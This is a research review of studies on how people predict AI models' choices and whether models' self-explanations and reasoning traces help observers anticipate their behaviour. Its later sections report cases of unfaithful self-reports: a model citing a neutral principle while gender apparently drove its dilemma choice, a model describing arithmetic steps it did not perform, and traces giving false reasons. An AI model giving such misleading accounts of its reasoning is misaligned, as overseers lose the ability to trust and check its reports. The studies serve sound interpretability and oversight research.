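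In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether seeing more results would correct the mistake. Participants decided 60 times whether a person or an AI should attempt a problem, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants then chose who should attempt ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

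The presentation of the AI considerably affected how participants divided the problems. For 59 participants, it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 34% of them gave it every problem. For the other 58, it was an anonymous "black box", and only 15% did so. The best division was chosen by 73% of the black-box group, compared with 55% of the chatbot group. Dreyfuss and Raux think the black box discouraged participants from projecting human difficulty onto the AI. If participants had instead just trusted it less, more of them should have given every problem to people, but nearly all of the difference was between giving the AI everything and dividing the problems correctly. The groups were small, so the experiment is worth repeating with more participants.

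### From expectations to use

People might abandon a good tool if they believe that mistakes on easy tasks are especially revealing. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on the website ParentData.org. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a reply about where in the car to install it and a reply about the best baby food are equally useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

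The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had failed to answer the same question. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as clearly more reasonable. Then 905 current or expecting parents saw either the reasonable failures or the unreasonable ones. The unreasonable failures reduced trust in the chatbot by 75% more than the reasonable ones did. At the end, participants chose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Afterwards, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. That is about 15 people and 6 people, so the usage figures are much less certain than the link figures.

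Dreyfuss and Raux regard the parents' reaction as a mistake, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But the parents saw only failures and couldn't have known that the researchers had selected them. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food may reasonably suspect that the chatbot is bad. Whether she is right depends on whether chatbots that make such errors are usually worse than others, which an experiment with a single chatbot can't determine. The experiment does show that people react differently to two equally useless answers, depending on how human the mistake seems.

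A more recent experiment did not find the effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched it attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complex ones with forks. The researchers decided in advance whether it would fail on one, three or five of them, and whether those would be the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

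Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The researchers had predicted that errors on simple diagrams would reduce bids more than errors on complex ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

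The study was large enough to detect a difference of about five cents, so an effect of that size is unlikely. A smaller effect is still possible, perhaps as large as that of seeing two more errors. Whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams significantly affected how useful participants expected AI to be, but did not significantly affect their bids. In an unplanned analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones, but those who regularly read or watched such material did not.

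Part of the explanation may be that the tool's weakness was easy to learn. Participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, followed by a summary of the results, so the failures were grouped together among the simplest diagrams. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can rely on a tool quite unlike them if they can see clearly where it fails. Nobody is confused, for example, by a calculator that is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The parents in the Dewey experiment, however, saw a few strange answers and no pattern they could use to predict another. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could also have bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave her average bid unchanged.

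### Predicting a model's choices

Many decisions that people might leave to a model have no correct answer. How much to give to a stranger depends on generosity, and how much to bet depends on attitude to risk. If a model behaves like a character with settled preferences, as the persona account holds, people might predict its choices in such decisions better than its performance on mathematics. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested this with 300 Americans in January 2025.

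The participants first made choices in nine economic problems for small amounts of money, with 1,000 tokens worth a dollar. They then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen on average when acting for a human user in the same nine problems and one new one. They read the exact instructions the chatbot had received but were not told which model it was. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice earned ten cents.

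The chatbot was GPT-4o, and the researchers prompted it to begin its reply with its choice, without any reasoning. They recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens and used them to calculate an average choice. The results therefore apply to GPT-4o's immediate choices, and it might have chosen differently after writing out its reasoning.

To measure how well participants did as a group, He and colleagues used a score they call relative prediction accuracy:

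r = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

P is the average prediction, Y is the model's average choice, and X is the participants' own average choice. A score of 1 means people predicted the model perfectly, and 0 means they predicted it would choose exactly as people do. At 0.5, their average prediction is halfway between the model's average choice and their own.

In one problem, participants could give any part of 100 tokens to a randomly chosen stranger. On average, they gave 27.27 tokens and predicted that the model would give 31.68. The model gave 48.94. The prediction was 17.26 tokens below the model's choice, and people's own choice was 21.67 below it, so the score is 1 − 17.26/21.67, or about 0.20. People expected the model to be more generous than they were, but their prediction was only about a fifth of the way from their own choice to the model's.

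That was the best score of the nine. The last column of the table gives the self-projection coefficient, which measures how strongly a participant's prediction depended on her own choice.

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Score | Self-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance to triple the bet) | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of 2.5 times the bet) | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
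| Tokens in 60 days that are worth 150 tokens in 30 days | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Give from 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give from 300 tokens | 80.36 | 90.38 | 142.61 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Give from 100 tokens, recipient gets double | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Give from 100 tokens, recipient gets half | 27.89 | 29.70 | 38.59 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
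| Guess two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

All nine scores were between 0.08 and 0.20. He and colleagues take this as evidence of anthropomorphic projection, because the group's average prediction was always much closer to people's choices than to the model's.

The score overstates how well participants did on the first problem. They predicted that the model would bet more than people did, but it bet much less. The formula ignores the direction of the adjustment, so their prediction scored 0.15, the same as an equally small adjustment in the right direction would have. In the other eight problems, participants adjusted in the right direction, so they seem to have had some idea of how the model differed from them but to have greatly underestimated the difference.

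GPT-4o was consistent in the simple giving problems. It gave away 49% of 100 tokens, 48% of 300 and, in the new problem, 48% of 200, so anyone who had seen one of these choices could have guessed the others. But it cooperated only 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both cooperate, but each does better individually by not cooperating. Someone who thought of the model as a generous person would have predicted its gifts well but overestimated how often it would cooperate.

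### Expecting the model to choose as oneself

Participants' predictions also varied with their own preferences. For each problem, He and colleagues fitted a straight line relating people's predictions to their own choices:

prediction = constant + ρ × own choice

The slope, ρ, is the self-projection coefficient in the table. It was 0.35 when participants chose how many of 100 tokens to give, so someone who gave ten tokens more than another participant predicted on average that the model would give 3.5 tokens more. In the prisoner's dilemma, those who cooperated put the model's rate of cooperation about 15 points higher than those who did not. All nine coefficients were well above zero. Careless answers tend to make the estimated slope too flat. When the researchers corrected for this in the betting and giving problems, the coefficients rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

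All the participants were predicting the same number, since the model had received the same instructions and no information about any of them. Generous and selfish participants therefore could not all be right to expect the model to choose roughly as they did. This makes self-projection easier to identify as an error than anthropomorphic projection, because whether that is an error depends on what the model chooses.

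Participants might only have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. He and colleagues checked this with the new problem, in which the model could give away some of 200 tokens and participants had not made the choice themselves. Those who had given more in the earlier giving problems also predicted that the model would give more. Their choices in those problems accounted for 11% to 18% of the variation in predictions, while their bets accounted for 4% or less. This suggests that people attributed their own generosity to the model rather than just repeating a number they remembered.

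Experience with AI did not noticeably help. Participants who used AI tools at least two days a week projected slightly less than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. They did not predict more accurately, and neither did people with paid subscriptions. The only habit clearly associated with better predictions was copying text from the experiment's web pages. The 11% of participants who did this at least once made errors about 15% smaller, perhaps because some of them had asked a chatbot. Ordinary use may teach people little about a model's preferences, since someone who asks for help with emails never sees how the model would divide 100 tokens with a stranger.

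### Do people predict each other any better?

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of the other participants instead of a model's. They projected their own preferences about as much as the earlier participants had. The coefficients ranged from 0.22 to 0.59, and the coefficient for the model was on average 0.87 times the coefficient for people.

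Their predictions were nevertheless much more accurate. Participants gave 20.13 of 100 tokens on average and predicted that others would give 23.93, an error of less than 4 tokens, compared with 17 for the model. In the guessing game, they predicted 48.54, and the true average was 49.30. The two experiments took place months apart with different groups, but group differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

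This accuracy does not require insight into other people. Suppose everyone predicts that others will choose as they would themselves. Generous people will predict too much generosity and selfish people too little, but these errors cancel because the people predicting are also the people being predicted. The average prediction therefore equals the average choice. If people predict a model's choices in the same way, their average prediction will be the same, but it will be right only if the model chooses as people do on average.

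Individual predictions show that people also misjudge other people by projecting from themselves. According to the fitted lines, someone who gave nothing would predict that other people gave about 13 tokens (they gave 20) and that the model gave about 22 (it gave 49). Her own selfishness misleads her in both cases, but much less about people, whose giving was closer to hers.

He and colleagues also put the same problems to three other models. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, gave 31.39 of 100 tokens, almost exactly the 31.68 that participants had predicted. The same predictions therefore scored 0.94 on this problem, up from 0.20 for the original model. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, GPT-4o mini cooperated 93% of the time, far above the predicted 51%. Projecting human behavior onto the model gave accurate predictions only where the model happened to behave like people.

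People may predict one another well partly because they are alike and partly because they have watched others share, bargain and gamble all their lives. This run can't separate that knowledge from projection, in which people assume others would choose as they would. A further experiment could ask people to predict the choices of a group that differs from them, such as people in a country where they typically give strangers much more. If participants adjusted correctly, they would be using knowledge of other people that they lack about models. If they predicted their own country's average, their success at home would be mostly due to resemblance.

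### Expecting a model to be more rational

People do not always expect a model to be like them. The evidence comes from the last game in the table, which economists call a beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so a player should choose around 33. But if the others all work this out and choose 33, she should choose around 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the only number that nobody has a reason to change once everyone has chosen it.

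In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the game in groups of three, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The number choosing zero rose from 3 (4.2%) to 11 (15.3%). When asked why, six of the 11 mentioned the models' ability to reason. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize, although all three players would have tied by choosing any same number.

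Because every student played against people first, some of the change may have come from practice. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before the one the researchers used for the comparison. In those sessions, the average fell by only 4.1, which could be due to chance, though students still chose zero more often against the models (16.7%, compared with 5.6% against people).

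In He and colleagues' study, participants made almost the opposite prediction. They chose 50.65 themselves and expected the model to choose 48.57, as if it would reason no further than they had. Differences in recruitment and instructions may help explain this. Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited students mainly from quantitative subjects and told them that their opponents were "advanced language models", while He and colleagues recruited from the general public and described a chatbot acting for a user. People may also have projected their own reasoning onto the models. The students who had shown that they understood the game were more likely than the others to choose zero against the models, perhaps because they expected the models to reason as they did. But projection can't be the whole explanation, since these students did not expect the same of their fellow students.

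Both groups were wrong about the models they faced. The versions of ChatGPT and Claude that the students played against each wrote a paragraph of reasoning and chose 50. GPT-4o, which the online participants faced, chose 24.13 without writing any reasoning. The online participants' guess of 48.57 would have been almost right for the older models, and the students' low predictions would have been more accurate for GPT-4o.

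The students would not have learned this from winning or losing. If two opponents choose 50, any lower number wins. A student who chose zero would set the target at about 22, which is closer to zero than to 50, and one who chose 29 would set it at about 29. Students who expected perfect rationality and students who expected ordinary human play would therefore all have won, and the result would not have shown them that they had misjudged their opponents.

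### When a wrong prediction costs something

In other situations, wrong expectations lead people to hand over decisions they should make themselves. A mathematical model by He and colleagues describes this. Suppose a woman receives an appeal from a charity. Let ω be how much more or less this charity deserves than an average one, and θ how much more or less generous she is than the average donor. The right gift for her differs from the average gift by ω + θ. Her loss is the square of the difference between what she gives and the right gift.

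She knows her own generosity but not how good the charity is. She can give her usual amount without checking, which costs her the variance of ω on average. She can investigate the charity at a cost of c and then give the right amount. Or she can leave the decision to an AI, which knows how good the charity is but not how generous she is. It gives ω + b, where b is its bias compared with the average donor. She wrongly believes that it will give

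ω + r·b + ρ·θ

An r below 1 represents anthropomorphic projection, and a ρ above 0 represents self-projection. When the AI's bias averages out to zero across charities, the loss she expects from delegating and the loss she really suffers are

expected loss = r²·E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²·θ²

true loss = E[b²] + θ²

where E[b²] is the average squared bias. The expected loss is never greater than the true loss, so she delegates too often.

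Suppose charities vary with a standard deviation of 10, so a donor who gives the usual amount loses 100 on average, while investigating brings a loss of 60. The AI has no bias, the donor is 12 more generous than average, and ρ is 0.4, about what the experiment found. She should investigate, since she would lose 12², or 144, by delegating. But she expects to lose only (0.6 × 12)², or about 52, so she delegates. A donor who is 20 more generous than average expects to lose 144 by delegating, so she investigates and loses 60. The donor with more unusual preferences ends up better off because the AI suits her so badly that even her biased prediction leads her to investigate.

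Under similar assumptions, improving the AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose a donor of average generosity notices only a fifth of the AI's bias (r = 0.2), and investigating isn't worthwhile for her. If the AI always gives 51 too much, she expects to lose about 104 by delegating, so she gives her usual amount instead and loses 100. If the developers reduce the bias to 49, she expects to lose only about 96, so she delegates and actually loses 2,401.

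No one delegated anything in He and colleagues' experiment, so these consequences follow from the assumptions and were not observed. The donor also never sees the results of her decisions. A real donor who noticed that an AI had given away far too much would probably stop using it, but someone whose AI chose a slightly worse pension plan might not notice for decades. The bids for the diagram tool also showed that a change in what people expect of an AI does not always change how much they use it.

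### How much depends on the model

The named models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and He and colleagues leave newer ones to future work. They also tested three other models, and their results show that the error in people's predictions can vary from model to model. When each model could give away 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave 49, GPT-4o mini 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash nothing. Participants did not know which model they were predicting, so no single prediction could have been right for all four. Five of the 27 scores for the other three models were above 0.5, meaning that in those cases people's predictions were closer to the model's choice than to their own.

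Some findings held for all four models. In the guessing game, the models chose between 22 and 34, while people expected 49, and no score was higher than 0.12. People also consistently overestimated how much the models would demand for waiting an extra month. The size of the error for bets and simple gifts, however, depended heavily on the model.

Self-projection does not depend on the model's choices in this way, because the coefficient compares participants' predictions only with their own choices. He and colleagues therefore expect self-projection to persist. It would become less of a mistake if models adapted to their users. For example, an AI that had seen a donor's past gifts could give closer to her usual amount, so she would be partly right to expect it to choose as she would.

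The results on mathematics also depend on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux say that their figures for ChatGPT come from an older model and are not a general claim about AI. Participants judged ChatGPT by how hard the problems are for humans. That tendency is a fact about people, but it misled them because this version of ChatGPT failed on about a fifth of the problems, whether they were easy or hard. With a model that solved nearly all 414 problems, the same participants would be almost right about the easy ones and far too pessimistic about the hard ones, so they would tend to do the hard problems themselves, although those are the ones they most need help with.

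## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

People might predict a model better if it explained its answers, because an explanation may also apply to other questions. To test this, researchers change the question and ask people who have read the explanation to predict the model's new answer.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for testing whether explanations help people predict a model. In one example, a model answers that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, and explains that most people in Morocco are Muslims, who do not eat pork. An observer infers from the explanation that pork is hard to find where most people are Muslims. The experimenter then asks the observer how the model would answer a changed question (a counterfactual), such as whether a bacon sandwich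 is hard to find in Casablanca. The observer applies the rule and predicts that the model will say yes. The experimenter then asks the model the changed question. If the model says that bacon sandwiches are easy to find, the prediction is wrong, even if they are actually hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues called this property of an explanation counterfactual simulatability, and measured it in two ways:

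precision = correct predictions / changed questions that the explanation settles

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

If an observer uses an explanation to predict the model's answers to ten changed questions and gets eight right, the explanation's precision is 0.8. A question about oysters in Lisbon would not count, because the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. Generality is also needed because a precise explanation may apply to only a narrow range of questions. For example, "Pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca because shops there rarely stock it" helps an observer predict answers only to near-copies of the original question.

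Chen and colleagues found that the explanations of models such as GPT-4 had low precision, and that the explanations people found convincing were no more precise than the others. They warned that training models to write explanations people approve of might therefore not make the explanations more useful for prediction.

Precision can be high even when the explanation doesn't help. For example, someone who knows Morocco could predict the answer about bacon without reading the explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that it is difficult to make sure people use the explanation and not their knowledge of the world. Later experiments deal with this by having observers predict both with and without the explanation, and counting only the improvement.

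*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help one language model predict how another will respond to new scenarios. The scenarios covered twelve topics related to safety, such as ethical reasoning. The study tried four kinds of explanation, including reasons written by the model being predicted. Averaged over all topics, none of them led to better predictions than giving no explanation. The models it used have long since been replaced, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

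### People as observers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran one of the few recent experiments with people. They used yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, whose answers depend on unstated facts ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?"). For each question, they collected a post-hoc explanation and a trace the model wrote when told to think step by step before answering.

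Twenty-eight volunteers predicted the answers of GPT-4, which the instructions called a robot. The experiment used 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions. In the first phase, participants saw an original question, GPT-4's answer to it and a changed version of the question. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation. Each time, they guessed GPT-4's answer to the changed question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

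Accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, but participants became much more confident, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model, but they call the improvement modest and uneven and say the study was too small to detect small effects reliably. Participants always saw the explanation in the second phase, so seeing the question again may account for some of the change.

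The researchers altered the question in a different way for each of the seven versions. Four versions followed fixed rules from linguistics, and language models wrote the other three freely.

| Change to the question | Example | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context | Whether an animal is a good pet, given that it is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replace a word | Whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
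| Change a quantity | Whether some birds fly instead of all birds | 82% | 84% |
| Reverse an assumption | Whether the president of France would visit Berlin, if France had no king | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |

When the new question reversed an assumption, participants predicted less accurately than chance, and the explanation barely helped. The explanation made almost no difference for the three versions written by models. Each row is based on only 100 predictions, so differences between rows in the size of the gain mean little.

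Participants also wrote down how they had made each guess. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model went on to apply. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about whether American schools guarantee lunch. Other explanations misled people. A participant who had read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer, and say that such details sometimes made people abandon a correct guess.

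### Models as observers

Language models make most of the predictions in this literature, and a model can make thousands in an afternoon at little cost. These predictions may not show how well human readers would do. Hong and Roth provide a rare comparison because they gave the task to both people and two model judges, a weaker and a stronger one.

The weaker judge's accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 percentage points when it saw traces and 31.5 when it saw post-hoc explanations. The stronger judge's rose by 14.9 and 15.6 points, compared with 2 points for people. The judges and people did not answer identical sets of questions, because the judges also predicted GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3. The judges could also decline to guess, whereas people had to answer. On the questions with added context, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% before it saw an explanation, which suggests that declining counted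 as a mistake. If so, part of the judges' gain came from guessing more often.

The model judges' predictions matched people's about 60% of the time on the questions that people had answered. Each question had only two possible answers, so two observers guessing at random would match about half the time. Results from model judges are therefore weak evidence about what people would predict from the same text. They also don't measure overconfidence, which was the largest effect on people in this experiment.

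The largest study of this kind, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), used only models as judges. It tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. In six of them, the model has to predict something about a person, such as whether a man in his forties with a certain kind of chest pain has heart disease. The seventh consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. The models gave their answer and explanation in varying order, so only some of the explanations were post-hoc.

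The researchers took each changed question from the same dataset, choosing a case that differed from the original in one or two features, for example a patient who was older and had higher blood pressure. This gave them 7,000 pairs of questions. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the answer to the first.

Mayne and colleagues report the results as Normalized Simulatability Gain:

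NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the share of predictions that the judges got wrong without explanations. For Qwen 3 32B, explanations raised the judges' average accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 10.3 points before rounding. The judges had been wrong in 28.8% of cases, so the NSG is 10.3/28.8, or about 36%. A score of 1 would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse.

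All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 reached 34.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 28.4%, so the most capable models did not give the most useful explanations. None could have reached 100%, because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. A judge that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have reached about 78%.

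For the Qwen 3 models, whose raw reasoning traces are available, the study also compared the traces with the explanations written for the user. The explanations were consistently more useful for prediction. They were also much shorter, averaging 135 words compared with 722, and the prompt had asked the models to state their reasons. Hong and Roth's judges likewise did no better with traces than with post-hoc explanations. The judges in both studies were models, but the length of the traces is probably at least as much of an obstacle for human readers.

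### How an unfaithful explanation can improve prediction

Explanations can improve prediction for several reasons, and not all of them require the explanation to report how the model reached its answer. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that explanations are faithful, though Mayne and colleagues define faithfulness roughly as helping an observer predict what the model will do on related questions.

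An explanation can have a high NSG even if it is true but incomplete. Suppose a bank's model decides on loans by income and postcode, but its explanations mention only income. An observer predicts its decisions on 100 changed applications, of which 80 differ from the original in income and 20 in postcode. Without an explanation, she gets 60 right. With it, she gets all 80 of the income cases and 5 of the postcode cases right. Her errors fall from 40 to 15, so the NSG is 25/40, or 62.5%, which is higher than any of the 18 models achieved. But the explanation would be useless to an applicant who was turned down because of her postcode.

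An explanation may also describe a procedure that the model did not use but that gives the same results. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku did addition, its explanation described carrying the one, which it had not done. Someone who believed that explanation would still predict the model's answers to most sums correctly.

Finally, an explanation can correct an observer's mistake. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, the judges wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues rightly regard this as a benefit. But Hong and Roth found that many of their human participants assumed the model would answer as it had before. People who assume this already expect few changes, so explanations may help them less than they helped the judges.

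The best evidence on how much of the gain depends on faithfulness comes from an experiment by Mayne and colleagues, who replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five families, the borrowed explanations retained between 88% and 95% of this gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the computation of the model being predicted.

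Mayne and colleagues found that, in every model family, a model's own explanation helped predict its answers better than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was more capable. The difference is statistically significant, and they take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation was that she had only recently joined, while Sonnet's was a combination of low pay, a junior post, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and longer service, the two models disagreed, and each model's explanation pointed to its own answer. Still, any sensible account of why someone might give an answer provided most of the benefit. Different models probably weigh factors such as symptoms and salaries in similar ways,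 so one model's explanation can often help people predict another's answers.

Averages also hide explanations that make predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five judges predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, and between 6% and 9% for most of the larger models. The label is somewhat unfair, because the judges might have been wrong without the explanation too. Some of the errors also occur because the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

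One case is hard to excuse in either way. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A reader who took the principle at face value would have predicted that it would choose to continue again, and would have learned nothing about the role that gender seems to have played.

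Explanations were least useful on these dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. All the Gemma 3 models had negative scores on them, as low as −30% for Gemma 3 12B. If this holds elsewhere, explanations are least reliable for decisions where people have no correct answer to check against and most want to know a model's reasons. But the result comes from one set of rather artificial dilemmas, and the models' explanations did help on the datasets about employees, incomes and patients.

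### Odd behaviour in real conversations

A model explaining a diagnosis based on a patient record with a dozen features will probably mention several of the important ones, but in an ordinary conversation, almost anything in the request might affect the reply. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system for studying such conversations. It takes many prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 replies to each from a model. A second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour still occurs. Another model checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

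In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returned numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually said 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names had evidently misled the model, even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly a few lines earlier.

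Each experiment gives an observer a test question, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the model's description of the range. Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the change was at most 15 points. The wrong options were hard to dismiss because CHIVE had selected each one as plausible enough to test.

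Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished edits that mattered from edits that did not with an AUROC of 0.81 when it read only the conversation and the proposed edit. The researchers then gave it three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or lists of concepts, but none improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually described both the feature in the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of the tools, and its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.65 with one.

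The models' own explanations did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did and gave the explanations to five judges of varying ability, whose predictions did not improve. They then trained the models on tens of thousands of CHIVE's reports, which taught the models to name specific causes and the edits that would reveal those causes. The new explanations helped the weakest judges but misled the strongest, because the models confidently described edits that would have made no difference. A strong judge already predicted well from the conversation alone, so it had more accuracy to lose by believing what the models said.

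Karvonen and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with Mayne and colleagues to the difference in tasks. In a medical record, the explanation and the changed question both concern a short list of features, whereas in the conversations the cause was often something nobody would think to mention, such as the name of a parameter. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post by the same researchers, adds that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and strange choices in short stories. Explanations failed even on these, which is not reassuring, but they might do better on deliberate and more complicated behaviour.

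The two studies' findings on self-knowledge also conflict. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the effect of edits on themselves and on each other. After training on the same examples, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The findings may differ because larger models have more self-knowledge, or because self-knowledge shows up in explanations but not in yes-or-no predictions, but neither study settles the question.

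The models wrote no reasoning trace in most of these experiments. When Karvonen and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason first, the judge's AUROC was 0.87, and they think the trace may have helped. But the test used a new set of behaviours, and nobody tested the judge on the same cases without the trace, so the new cases may have been easier to predict.

Some of the traces did not help. In one case, a user gave the model a list of 14 television programmes and asked for a story about two of them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first programme on the list, in all 30 replies, and its trace gave the programme's popularity as the reason. When CHIVE moved the title to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies, so the choice had depended largely on position.

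In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the first fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 replies, the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson instead. In 27 of the 30 traces, it planned the events of the timeline without mentioning how it would portray him. These traces contained no false reason, but a reader could have followed the planning and still been surprised by the reply.

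### Training a program to forecast from the trace

A reasoning trace may contain patterns that help predict what the model will do, even if its words are unreliable. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) tested this by training a program to make predictions from traces without requiring it to read them as explanations.

The program, called a behavior forecaster, predicts rerun consistency and counterfactual sensitivity. Rerun consistency is the probability that the model will give the same answer when asked the same question again. If a model answers yes in seven of ten runs and no in three, each yes run has a consistency of 0.67, because six of the other nine runs agree with it, and each no run has a consistency of 0.22, because two of the other nine agree. Counterfactual sensitivity is how much the answer depends on a particular part of the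 question. If a model always answers yes, but does so in only two of ten runs after the experimenter removes a sentence, that sentence has a sensitivity of 0.8.

Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster from a copy of the model they wanted to predict, using many of that model's traces and the measured results. The questions were mathematical word problems, logic puzzles and factual claims to check against Wikipedia. For comparison, they gave the same traces to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had to rely on what the text said. The table shows how well each forecaster ranked the cases for a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-2B, on the logic puzzles and factual claims. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

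| Observer | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the trace | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the trace | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The two readers are far larger models than the forecaster and used over 10,000 times as much computing power. They could identify to some extent which parts of a question mattered, but were poor at predicting whether the model would repeat its answer. A confident-sounding trace is apparently weak evidence that the model would reach the same conclusion again.

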